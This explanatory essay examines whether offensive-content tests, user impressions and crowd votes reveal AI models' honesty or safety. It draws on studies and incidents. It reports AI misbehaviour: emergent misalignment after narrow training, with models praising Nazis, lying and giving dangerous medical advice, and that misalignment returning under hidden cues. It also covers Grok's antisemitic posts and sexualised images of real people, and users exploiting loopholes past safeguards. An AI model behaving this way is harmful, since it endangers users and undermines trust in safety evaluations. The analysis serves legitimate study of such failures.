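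Users who take one refusal as proof that a model is safe could be badly wrong, since rewording a request is sometimes enough to get an answer. A study of this belief would have to ask people who had seen a refusal to predict how the model would respond to other dangerous requests, including rewordings of the first, and compare their predictions with its actual replies.

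## Does saying offensive things show that a model is honest or safe?

Some users ask a model to say or approve something offensive and treat the answer as a sign of the model's honesty, bias or safety. These *offensive-content tests* spread mostly as screenshots on the social network X, and a US executive order now cites the result of one.

### From a bomb to an executive order

In early 2023, users asked ChatGPT whether it would be morally acceptable to say a racial slur aloud if that were the only way to disarm a nuclear bomb, nobody would hear the slur, and there was no time to evacuate anyone. ChatGPT answered that it would not. Goforth reports in *People are mad ChatGPT isn't falling for their absurd hypotheticals* that the Daily Dot got a similar answer when it tried the question. One widely shared post called the reply a perfect summary of what people mean by "woke institutional capture",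 and Elon Musk responded, "Concerning."

On 24 February 2024, an X user asked Google's Gemini whether it would be okay to misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a prominent transgender woman, to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Gemini's answer was no, which Elon Musk called "extremely alarming" because Google was putting Gemini into all its products. The Daily Dot (2024) then reported that Musk's own chatbot, Grok, gave nearly the same answer, calling intentional misgendering "never acceptable". According to DESIblitz, Jenner herself thought misgendering her would be fine in those circumstances.

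Google was already in trouble over Gemini's pictures. The BBC's *Why Google's 'woke' AI problem won't be an easy fix* describes an image of the US Founding Fathers that included a black man, and one of German soldiers from the Second World War that included an Asian woman. In a memo reproduced in Slashdot's *Google CEO Calls AI Tool's Controversial Responses 'Completely Unacceptable'*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that some of the Gemini app's text and image responses had shown bias.

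On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means, among other things, that developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. The order opens with what it presents as examples of models putting ideology before truth, including the historical pictures and the answer about misgendering and a nuclear apocalypse.

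The Office of Management and Budget issued the rules for applying the order on 11 December 2025, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the guidance expires after two years unless the office decides otherwise. A company that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract, as Axios reported in *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025). By May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) was explaining the requirements in a letter about its own purchasing.

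The Jenner question came up again in early 2026, when Christopher Stanley, a security engineer at X, asked three chatbots to answer it in one word. Gemini and ChatGPT answered no and Grok answered yes, according to *Chilling*, a commentary in The Western Journal, a conservative site. Musk reposted the screenshots.

### What a "no" might reveal

Stanley was concerned about which AI model governments choose because they are building AI deep into their systems. In support, The Western Journal cites US Government Accountability Office figures showing that generative AI uses across 11 federal agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

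The argument starts from the premise that millions of lives matter more than one word. If a model says it would be wrong to say the word to save them, then either it ranks the word above the lives or it follows a rule that no consequence can override. Either would be dangerous in a system that helps officials make decisions, and a model that gets such an easy comparison wrong may do worse on harder ones. Thought experiments leave out realistic details on purpose, so mocking the scenario as absurd, as many people did, is a weak reply.

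National Review's *Why You Can't Make ChatBotAI Say Racial Slurs, No Matter What*, also from a conservative publication, gives a better reply. The writer noticed that ChatGPT had rejected the slur "even in a hypothetical scenario like the one described", and took this to mean that the bot was declining to play a rhetorical game. The bomb in the scenario does not exist, and a chatbot's reply can only put words on a screen. A friend of the writer's added that a program living in a world of "pure discourse" would naturally rather kill imaginary people than perform a prohibited speech act.

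This explains the answer but doesn't quite excuse it. The users asked ChatGPT only whether saying a slur would be acceptable, and it could have said yes without writing anything offensive. In one reply, it suggested looking for another way to disarm the bomb "even if it seems unlikely to succeed", which is terrible advice. The screenshots therefore exposed a fault. But refusal training can make a model avoid anything that resembles a forbidden request, so a model with sound priorities everywhere else might have given the same answer. Defenders of the test need evidence that the fault extends beyond questions about slurs and misgendering.

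### One word or a reason

If a model really ranked avoiding misgendering above human survival, it should do so whether or not it can explain its answer. Opper, an AI software company, has run the Jenner question in a format where models give reasons with their votes. In Opper's *If the only way to stop a nuclear apocalypse was to misgender*, 21 of 24 votes were yes, including votes from GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4. A smaller Opper poll of six models, including GPT-5.2, was unanimous.

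| | The question, in short | ChatGPT or GPT models | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Is a slur acceptable if it disarms a bomb? | No | – | – |
| February 2024 | Is misgendering acceptable if it stops a nuclear apocalypse? | – | No | No |
| Early 2026 | Would you misgender to stop one? Answer in one word | No | No | Yes |
| Opper's polls (undated) | Would you misgender to stop one? (with reasons) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

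Most models in the polls called misgendering disrespectful, compared it with billions of deaths and chose the smaller harm. Several added that they would apologise afterwards. The three that voted no were Llama 4 Scout, Nemotron Nano 12B and Qwen 3 30B, all modest models by 2026 standards. Llama 4 Scout also contradicted itself: it described allowing the apocalypse as "morally reprehensible" and then voted to allow it.

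The comparison suggests that the one-word format produced the "no" answers, but it can't prove this. Stanley's screenshots showed consumer chatbots, whose exact versions are unclear, and Opper may have used different versions. Almost every model also answered only once per poll, and could answer differently on a second run. A proper experiment would ask the same model both forms of the question many times.

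It would also need a control, because a model that says yes to everything, or is indifferent to giving offence, would pass Stanley's test too. A study of the car-wash puzzle dealt with this problem by pairing each scenario with one without the hidden requirement. Here, the second question could ask whether the model would misgender Jenner to save a minute on a form. A model with sensible priorities should say yes to the first question and no to the second.

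Opper's *The only way to save the world from nuclear apocalypse* shows that a model's answer depends heavily on whether it accepts the premise. In this variant, which names Kylie Jenner, five of six models voted yes after a debate. GPT-5.4 noted that another model's objection was mainly to the scenario's realism, and replied that the task was to answer the hypothetical as given. A model that rejects the scenario may still have ordinary views about nuclear war.

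### Forcing a model to take sides

Political scientists and computer scientists had already encountered the problem with forced answers. Many had given language models the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned". It offers four answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, with no neutral option, and places the respondent on a left–right scale and a libertarian–authoritarian scale. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that 10 of 12 earlier papers had used prompts meant to make the model pick an option.

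Without pressure to pick an option, neither version of GPT-4 ever picked one, and the most compliant of the ten models tested, a version of Mistral 7B, did so for only 76% of the statements. In a sample of the replies that didn't count as valid answers, 63% gave arguments for both sides. Adding pressure, such as "or I will lose my job", made GPT-3.5 choose most of the time but had little effect on GPT-4. So a forced answer often replaces a more balanced one the model would have given by default.

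The forced answers also depended on trivial changes in wording. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when Röttger and his co-authors asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when they asked for its "view". Its answers changed between agreement and disagreement on 23 of the 62 statements when the question was reworded. Rewording could move its position on the compass by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 write opinion pieces or similar texts instead of choosing from a list, its answers switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements, and on none did they switch the other way.

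Röttger and colleagues recommend making only "local" claims about a model's values, limited to the setting of the test. Stanley showed that two chatbots gave a certain one-word reply to the Jenner question. The claim about how they would serve a government goes far beyond that result.

Forced questions can still be useful. GPT-3.5 and Mistral scored in the left-libertarian quarter of the political compass under every wording. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the format partly because earlier research found that models lean the same way across different questionnaires, and because generating millions of longer, free-text answers would take too much computation. Averaging over many questions can reveal a broad lean even when individual answers are unstable. An offensive-content test has only one question, which people usually chose because the answer was shocking.

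The choice of which answers to share matters as much as the wording. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives an outrageous answer 1% of the time and 500 people try the question. There is a more than 99% chance that at least one of them gets the outrageous answer, and everyone else will see that screenshot. The early cases had better support, since the Daily Dot reproduced ChatGPT's answer in 2023 and several people got similar answers from Grok in 2024. But a reader who sees only the screenshot can't tell whether the answer is typical or rare.

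A survey avoids this problem by choosing the questions in advance. In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge the political slant of answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. People, including many Democrats, saw most of the models as left-leaning, though telling a model to be neutral reduced the slant they perceived. The critics who were angry about the screenshots therefore had a point about the general direction of the slant. But people rated Google's models among the least slanted, contrary to what the Gemini screenshots from the year before suggested.

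The survey measured how slanted answers seemed, and an accurate answer can seem slanted to someone who dislikes it. Agreement between the parties makes that explanation less likely. The survey is also much closer than a screenshot to what a government buyer needs. The Office of Management and Budget seems to take a similar view, since its guidance suggests that agencies ask for the results of bias tests, such as matched pairs of prompts on political topics, and for scores on honesty and accuracy. These requests are optional, and agencies must ask only for a usage policy, documents describing the model, help for users and a way to complain about particular outputs.

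### Why bluntness sounds sincere

People who praise a model for being offensive often mean that it is being honest. They may have learned to link the two from dealing with other people. *Tell It Like It Is* (Rosenblum, Schroeder and Gino, 2019) reports experiments with 4,956 people on *politically correct* language, defined as language used to seem sensitive to others' feelings, especially those of disadvantaged people. Speakers who used politically incorrect labels seemed colder but also more authentic, in the sense of being less open to outside influence. One experiment suggests that they seemed more authentic because they seemed less strategic.

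The effect depended on who was listening. When a speaker called undocumented immigrants "illegals", conservatives found the speaker especially authentic and liberals found the speaker especially cold. The pattern reversed when the speaker insulted a group that conservatives sympathised with, such as by calling poor white people "white trash". So whether a speaker seems authentic depends partly on how the listener feels about the group being insulted. A user who finds Grok honest when it insults one group might therefore find it nasty when it insults another.

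In the last experiment, the researchers paired people for political debates and told some of them to use politically correct language and others to avoid it. Partners thought the debaters who used politically correct language were easier to persuade, but both groups of debaters reported changing their minds to a similar degree. Self-reports are an imperfect measure of persuasion, but these don't support the idea that blunt speakers hold their views more firmly.

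Other papers by Francesca Gino have faced allegations of data fabrication, which she denies, so readers may wonder whether this one is reliable. Her two co-authors audited it and report on the website Many Co-Authors that Gino neither collected nor analysed the data, that the raw data exist for every study, and that they found two small errors which didn't affect the conclusions.

Whether people who swear are more honest is a separate dispute. *Frankly, We Do Give a Damn* (Feldman et al., 2017) reported that they are, based on three studies. In the first, 276 people described their swearing and completed a *lie scale*, a set of questions such as "Have you ever cheated at a game?" Hardly anyone can truthfully give the virtuous answer to every question, so the researchers treated many virtuous answers as a sign of lying. People who swore more gave fewer virtuous answers, so the researchers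 counted them as more honest.

de Vries, Hilbig and colleagues (2018), in *Still Misinterpreting Lie Scales*, argue that this gets the scale backwards. Someone applying for a job has a reason to exaggerate their virtue, but someone filling in an anonymous survey doesn't. In such surveys, people with high scores also tend to be those whom others describe as honest, and they cheat less in experiments. The critics also point out an awkward consequence of the original reading. A nearly identical scale contains the item "I never swear". If claims of virtue are lies, then people who say they seldom swear are probably lying about that too, and the result would link swearing with dishonesty after all.

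That objection seems decisive against the first study, but it doesn't apply to the second, which covered about 75,000 Facebook users. According to the University of Cambridge, those who swore more also used more words such as "I" and "me", which earlier research had linked with honesty. This evidence is indirect, since nobody checked whether the users' posts were true. Feldman and colleagues warned, in a passage quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Well, Son of a Biscuit*, that their studies were correlational and didn't show that people who swear more behave better.

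Even if people who swear did tend to be more honest, there would be no obvious reason to expect the same of a chatbot, which risks nothing by being blunt. A company can make a chatbot blunt by adding a sentence to its instructions.

### Offence and accuracy

xAI's experience with Grok shows how that can go wrong. On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler on X, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed posts and apologised. It blamed a change to the software around the model, which had been live for 16 hours and had brought back old instructions. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". This is the company's own account, but if it is right, Grok's new frankness came from a line of text and showed nothing about what the model represented as true.

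The posts weren't accurate either. In some, Grok attacked a person with a Jewish surname for supposedly celebrating the deaths of children in a Texas flood, but the account appears to have been a hoax. Grok might have noticed this if it had checked its facts before accusing someone, but permission to give offence didn't make it check.

In September 2026, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* reported that Grok had repeatedly called an altered photograph from a White House dinner authentic. ChatGPT and Gemini, the two chatbots that failed Stanley's test, rejected the picture, and Microsoft's Copilot said it had too little evidence to tell. One photograph can't rank the assistants for accuracy, but it does show that a chatbot can give the "right" answer about Jenner and still get a fact wrong.

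Users also could not identify the accurate models by whether they answered yes to the Jenner question, because nearly every model in Opper's larger poll did. Those models came from many companies and differed greatly in size.

The defenders have a stronger case with Gemini's pictures, where trying to avoid offence made the model less accurate, as courting offence also can. An image of the Founding Fathers that includes a black man is historically wrong, and it came from an effort to avoid racial bias. Stewart Gloster's *Trump's Order Against 'Woke AI' Will Create Real Harm* (2025) strongly criticises the executive order but concedes that the pictures were "a real design failure" in which good intentions distorted the facts.

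Whether someone should misgender another person to prevent a war is a moral question that no historical record can settle, although the executive order presents the misgendering answer alongside the pictures as if both had the same fault. A model that answers no has made a bad moral judgement by most people's standards, and perhaps a partisan one, but it hasn't made a factual error. It's harder to tell whether the answer was honest, because that depends on whether it matches what the model would say in neutral conditions, and the models' answers to this question seem to change with the format.

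### Polite models and dangerous ones

In 2023, ChatGPT's propriety alarmed conservatives, while other critics worried that it was superficial. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, argued in *Inside the Heart of ChatGPT's Darkness* that ChatGPT seldom said anything overtly racist and so gave people the illusion that its makers had toxic output under control. People had sent him examples of violent and false material that they had coaxed out of it. Marcus called the safeguards "lipstick on an amoral pig" and maintained that they worked by matching text, without any understanding of right and wrong. A year later, his *Has Google gone too woke?* extended the complaint to Gemini.

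Unlike Stanley, Gaumond and Wittes (2023) treated offensive output as evidence against a model's safety. Their article for the legal website Lawfare, *It Was Smart for an AI*, showed that ChatGPT would write bigoted material despite its rules, even after it had said in a podcast interview that it would not do so again. They called hateful output "just a stand-in" for other violations, reasoning that if a user could get past that rule, someone could presumably get past the rules on bomb-making, self-harm or disinformation.

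Marcus therefore warned against inferring safety from polite output, while Gaumond and Wittes inferred a wider danger from offensive output. Researchers can now test both ideas on models they have deliberately made worse through *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) recounts the original discovery, in which a model trained to write insecure code also praised Nazis, lied when asked factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice.

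In *Nature*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on insecure code with models trained to comply with harmful requests. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a related experiment on a version of GPT-4o that the company had trained never to refuse a query.

| | When someone makes an openly harmful request | In other situations |
|---|---|---|
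| Trained on insecure code | Usually refuses | Misbehaves across many subjects |
| Trained to comply with harmful requests | Complies | No comparable misbehaviour |
| GPT-4o version never trained to refuse | Trained to answer | Harmful answers in a few narrow areas (7% of the evaluation) |

The first row supports Marcus's warning. Someone who tested the insecure-code model by asking for hateful or violent material would usually be refused and might conclude that the model was safe, even though it gave other people dangerous advice. OpenAI's results also support the warning. Its researchers trained both the ordinary GPT-4o and the never-refusing version on incorrect information, and the two became misaligned to a similar degree, so training to refuse had given the ordinary model no real protection.

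The other rows limit what Gaumond and Wittes's test can show. As they feared, a model that breaks one rule at a user's request may well break others, which is a serious weakness. But complying with bad requests doesn't mean that it will mislead or harm people who don't make such requests. The exceptions in OpenAI's experiment still matter, because one of the narrow areas was suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user.

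It also matters who raised the offensive idea. Ordinary models rarely praise Nazis in reply to a harmless question, so when one does, this is strong evidence that something is wrong with the model or its instructions. A hateful sentence that a user has worked hard to extract is much weaker evidence about the model's general behaviour, though it does reveal a security problem. In August 2026, for instance, IBTimes UK reported that users had exploited a loophole to make Grok post offensive messages, so the ones about its owner, Musk, should not be taken as Grok's candid opinion of him.

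### A model that swears

People can easily confuse rudeness with danger, and so can the language models that researchers use to grade other models. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, a blog post, describes an experiment in which a small Llama model was trained on about 2,000 factual answers rewritten to include swearing. Two other models had screened the answers to remove hostility, errors and anything else objectionable. The trained model then answered the questions from the first emergent-misalignment study, and another model graded its replies from 0 (misaligned) to 100.

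The grader kept marking down harmless replies for their language, even after the author told it that profanity was acceptable. It gave a zero to a foul-mouthed reply that asked a bored user what was boring them and offered to help. The author read the 75 replies with the worst grades and found only 10 that were clearly malicious and two more that were selfish. Models trained on the same kind of answers without the swearing gave no malicious replies, so training on the profane answers did some harm, but much less than the automatic grades suggested. The author concludes that the model took on the character of someone who swears a lot.

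This was one person's experiment on a small model, with relatives checking a few of the ratings, but other informal work is consistent with it. In *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, training on crude but harmless answers also produced some misalignment. In *There are at least 2 emergent misalignment directions*, megasilverfist found that models trained on profanity changed internally in a different way from other misaligned models. A foul-mouthed model may therefore have a different underlying problem from a malicious one.

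Researchers disagree about why this happens. OpenAI's explanation is that narrow training brings out a bad character, or persona, that the model could already play. If so, an offensive remark could be a sign of the whole character. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject that account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They could predict how badly a model would reply to a question from how similar the question was to the harmful training examples, measured in the model's representations from before that training. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the correlation between a question's distance from those examples and bad behaviour averaged −0.73. They found no general "misalignment direction" shared by different models.

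They argue that whether a test for offensive content detects a fault depends on how closely its question resembles whatever went wrong in training. A single question about slurs would miss a problem in code or medicine. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that measured rates of misalignment also vary with the model and the training set-up, and that researchers need to separate misalignment from loss of ability. For example, Llama 4 Scout's muddled vote on the apocalypse reads more like poor reasoning than contempt for human life.

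### Answers learned for the test

Grok's answer to the Jenner question changed from no in 2024 to yes in 2026. xAI may have improved the model's moral judgement generally, or it may have trained the model on similar questions, which had embarrassed the company in public. Google also had an incentive to fix such answers, and Musk said in 2024 that a senior Google executive had promised a fix within months. Once a question becomes famous, a good answer to it is weaker evidence of a model's moral judgement.

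In an Anthropic experiment described in *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training older Claude models to behave better on a test made of fictional dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the scores, but the models did no better on separate audits of their behaviour. Other training did carry over to very different situations. Teaching a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, and training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have also helped.

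The experiment counts against the strongest part of Marcus's argument. If safeguards could only match surface patterns, training a model to give ethical advice should not have changed how it acted when it faced a dilemma itself. But a user can't tell from one good answer which kind of training produced it.

Developers can't always tell from a standard test whether a model is safe, either. *Conditional misalignment* examined three common remedies for emergent misalignment, such as further training on harmless data. The treated models could seem well behaved on the usual questions, but the broad misbehaviour returned when the researchers added cues from the original harmful training, such as features of a coding task. A model like that might answer a question about slurs and bombs well and still misbehave in the work it was bought to do.

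Around the turn of 2026, for example, Grok was making sexualised images of real people, including children, for anyone who asked. Masnick and Bode have covered the subsequent lawsuits and arrests on the website Techdirt. Not long after Grok was making these images, Stanley held it up as the chatbot with the right priorities. The Jenner question did not reveal the problem because it tested only whether Grok was willing to offend in a good cause. A safe assistant must also be willing to refuse harmful requests.

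Someone who worries about AI and nuclear war could more directly test how models act in a nuclear crisis. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) describes a simulation in which leading models faced a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, called the results "sobering". A simulated crisis is artificial, and a model may act differently in a real one. Unlike a one-word answer about Caitlyn Jenner, though, the simulation shows what a model does when put in the role that worried Stanley.

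## When are users' impressions right, and what improves them?

Users sometimes notice that an assistant has changed before its maker does. In early August 2025, people began to complain that Anthropic's Claude was giving worse answers. At first the company couldn't tell these complaints from normal variation in feedback, but they became more frequent, and in late August it started to investigate. *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes what the company found.

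### Three faults that the tests missed

All three faults were in the systems that run Claude, not in the trained model. From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for an upcoming version that could read much longer texts. This error affected about 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made it far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests.

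Two more faults appeared in the last week of August. A wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might have an obvious syntax error. A change to the software that picks each token also exposed an older bug, which sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

Anthropic's standard tests didn't pick up the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The complaints were confusing because each fault had different symptoms and affected different products at different rates. When complaints surged on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the traffic.

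The people who complained were better placed to notice a problem than someone who tries a chatbot once. They used Claude for the same kind of work every day, so they could compare its answers with last month's. Many were programmers, who can spot some mistakes quickly because broken code doesn't run. They also sent far more requests. If a fault hits 0.8% of requests at random, someone who sends 20 has a 15% chance of encountering it, and someone who sends 400 has a 96% chance. The real fault was less evenly spread. Once a conversation went to the wrong server, its later messages usually went there too, so some people had a long run of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual.

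Users could tell that something was wrong but couldn't identify the cause. Anthropic said it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders have only its word for this, but the faults it describes would explain the symptoms. Not every complaint can have been right, though. In the first three weeks, more than 99% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the correct servers, so some people who were disappointed then had probably just had an ordinary bad answer. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison thought the episode notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded.

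### The same thing again in 2026

Programmers complained again in March and April 2026, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Fortune (2026) reported that some had cancelled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again traced the complaints to three causes:

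| Change | In effect | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude reasoned less by default, to save time | 4 March to 7 April | It seemed less intelligent |
| A bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | It became forgetful and repetitive |
| An instruction limited most final replies to 100 words, and text between actions to 25 | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

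The model had not changed this time either, and software that used it directly through Anthropic's API was unaffected. People who said "Claude" had got worse were right about the assistant but not the model.

Anthropic's staff and tests at first failed to reproduce the problems, partly because two unrelated experiments were hiding the deletion bug from the company's own engineers. The word limits had also passed several weeks of testing. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, and one of them showed a 3% drop. Anthropic said that users who sent in reports or posted specific, reproducible examples made it possible to find the faults. An example that somebody else can run is much better evidence than a general feeling that the tool has got worse, because the company can use it to compare versions directly.

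### Developers who felt faster

Daily use doesn't improve every judgement. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether AI tools made experienced programmers faster (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

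The measure was the change in average completion time:

change = (time with AI allowed ÷ time with AI forbidden) − 1

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts were also wrong, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning experts 38%.

The developers were experts on their own code, and most had used language models for tens or hundreds of hours. But none of them did the same task both ways, so they never saw the comparison they were asked to estimate. The Claude users had an easier question to answer because they could remember how the tool had behaved a few weeks earlier.

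The slowdown itself is now out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial were now 18% faster with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). The 47 new developers were 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include zero, but METR believes the true gains are probably larger.

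METR's reason is that developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. This evidence relies on developers' expectations, which METR's first trial found were off by about 40 percentage points. But cutting a task from 20 hours to two saves 90% of the time, so an error of that size would still leave a large saving. Developers who feel faster now are probably right, unlike those in early 2025, though they may be wrong about how much faster they are.

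A May survey by METR (2026) suggests that it is still hard to judge how much AI helps. The median answer from 349 technical workers was that AI made them three times as fast. When they considered the *value* of their work instead, the median answer was that AI raised it by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording. People may use AI for things that would have been slow to do by hand but weren't worth much, such as an elaborate dashboard for a small dataset. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold rise in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

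METR's own employees reported smaller gains from AI than any other group. They knew about the 2025 trial, so they may have corrected for the bias it found. Alternatively, they may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with the work they do. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, which would mean that learning about a bias can reduce it. The survey can't show which explanation is right because it couldn't check anyone's real gain.

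### Overrating a score

The developers misjudged how much AI had helped them. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in October 2025) tested a related skill, judging the quality of work done with AI. Participants answered 20 logic problems from the US Law School Admission Test and had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once on each. They then estimated how many they had got right.

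All 246 people in the first experiment used ChatGPT. For the second, the team recruited 500 people and kept 452 for the analysis. About half of these worked without AI, and everyone was promised a £0.50 bonus for an accurate estimate.

| | Estimated score | Actual score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, with ChatGPT | 16.5 | 13.0 | 3.5 |
| Second experiment, with ChatGPT | 17.1 | 13.3 | 3.8 |
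| Second experiment, without AI | 13.6 | 9.7 | 3.9 |

ChatGPT raised people's scores by more than three points, and they overestimated their scores by almost four. People who worked without it overestimated theirs just as much, and were about as good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones (a discrimination score of 0.61, compared with 0.62 for ChatGPT users). The title of HIIT's press release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, therefore overstates what the second experiment found.

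Without AI, the weakest performers usually overrate their results the most, a pattern called the Dunning–Kruger effect. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, reports that with ChatGPT, weak and strong performers inflated their scores by similar amounts. In the raw figures from the first experiment, however, the lowest-scoring group guessed 4.5 points too high and the highest-scoring group 1.7. Fernandes and colleagues base their claim on a statistical model, in which a general tendency to guess high was enough to explain the pattern among ChatGPT users. Explaining the pattern among people without AI also required assuming that weak performers knew less about how they were doing.

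The finding that drew most attention was that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", as Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, put it in the press release. ChatGPT users had rated their own knowledge of AI in a questionnaire, and those who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores more. The correlation was about 0.2 in both experiments, so claimed understanding accounted for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. The correlation was even weaker for the parts of the questionnaire about judging AI critically and using it in practice.

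The causal link is also doubtful. Nobody tested what the participants knew about AI, and people who overestimate their skill at logic may also overestimate their technical knowledge. The result suggests that feeling knowledgeable about AI doesn't protect people from misjudging it, but gives no reason to think that learning about AI makes them worse at judging it.

Using ChatGPT for the whole test didn't correct people's view of it either, as they never learned which of its answers were wrong. Before the first experiment, participants expected it to solve an average of about 16.5 of the 20 problems on its own. Afterwards they thought it would have solved about 17.7, when its real average was 13.65. A few impossible answers above 20 distort both of the participants' averages, but the estimate also rose in groups where nobody seems to have given one.

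### What a million small judgements reward

One hope is that individual errors cancel out when enough people vote. Chatbot Arena turns its visitors' votes between pairs of replies into a ranking. The standard method gives each model a strength β, chosen so that the strengths fit the votes as well as possible:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

Random errors cancel out in this calculation, but a preference that most voters share doesn't. In *Does style matter?* (August 2024), the site's operators, LMSYS, looked for such preferences by adding terms to the formula for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. They divided each difference by the two replies' combined total, so 20 extra tokens mattered much more between replies of 20 and 40 tokens than between replies of 500 and 520.

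Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were all between 0.019 and 0.031. Between two equally strong models, an advantage of one unit on the site's length scale raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. That is a modest effect in a single vote, but it can move a model a long way when many competitors are close together:

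| | Rank from votes alone | Rank after correcting for style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

The top two models held the same places in both rankings, so the votes did reflect real differences. But the two rankings put GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Opus in opposite orders.

Tone also affects which replies users prefer. For *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues had another model label the tone of each reply. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. When they corrected the ranking for tone and emoji as well as length and formatting, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time,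 which the researchers suggest came from requests such as "Roast me".

Correcting for style may remove credit that a model deserves, because a reply that works through a problem step by step tends to be both longer and more often right. LMSYS acknowledged this and said that experiments would be needed to separate the effect of style from that of quality. Even a perfect correction would only rank what people prefer apart from style, and they may still prefer a wrong answer they can't check. At least one rival ranking now corrects for style too. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking from September 2025 that adjusts for length, formatting and how long a reply takes to load.

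### Changing what the user sees

If people can't judge an answer's reliability from its style, the assistant could help by saying how sure it is. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system's answers began by expressing doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but...", people trusted it less, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

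This agrees with the earlier finding that people judged answers more accurately when the wording matched the model's own confidence. It is hard, though, to get a real assistant to express doubt about the answers that are likely to be wrong. An assistant that hedges everything doesn't help users choose which answers to check, and one that hedges at random will lead them to reject good answers.

A general warning has the same weakness. The warning about sycophancy, which appeared whether or not a reply was flattering, slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot but had no clear effect on how much the chatbot persuaded them. More specific information has worked better. In the experiment with school mathematics, people chose better between a human and an AI once they knew the level of each problem, because they could then see where the AI had the advantage.

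Products could also show which tools are connected, so that someone about to paste in a link would see that the assistant can't open it. This suggestion is based more on observation than experiment. Users seem to drop a mistaken belief when they see the assistant fail, and with a notice that web access is off, they would see the limit before the failure. The notice would not help with errors in the answer itself.

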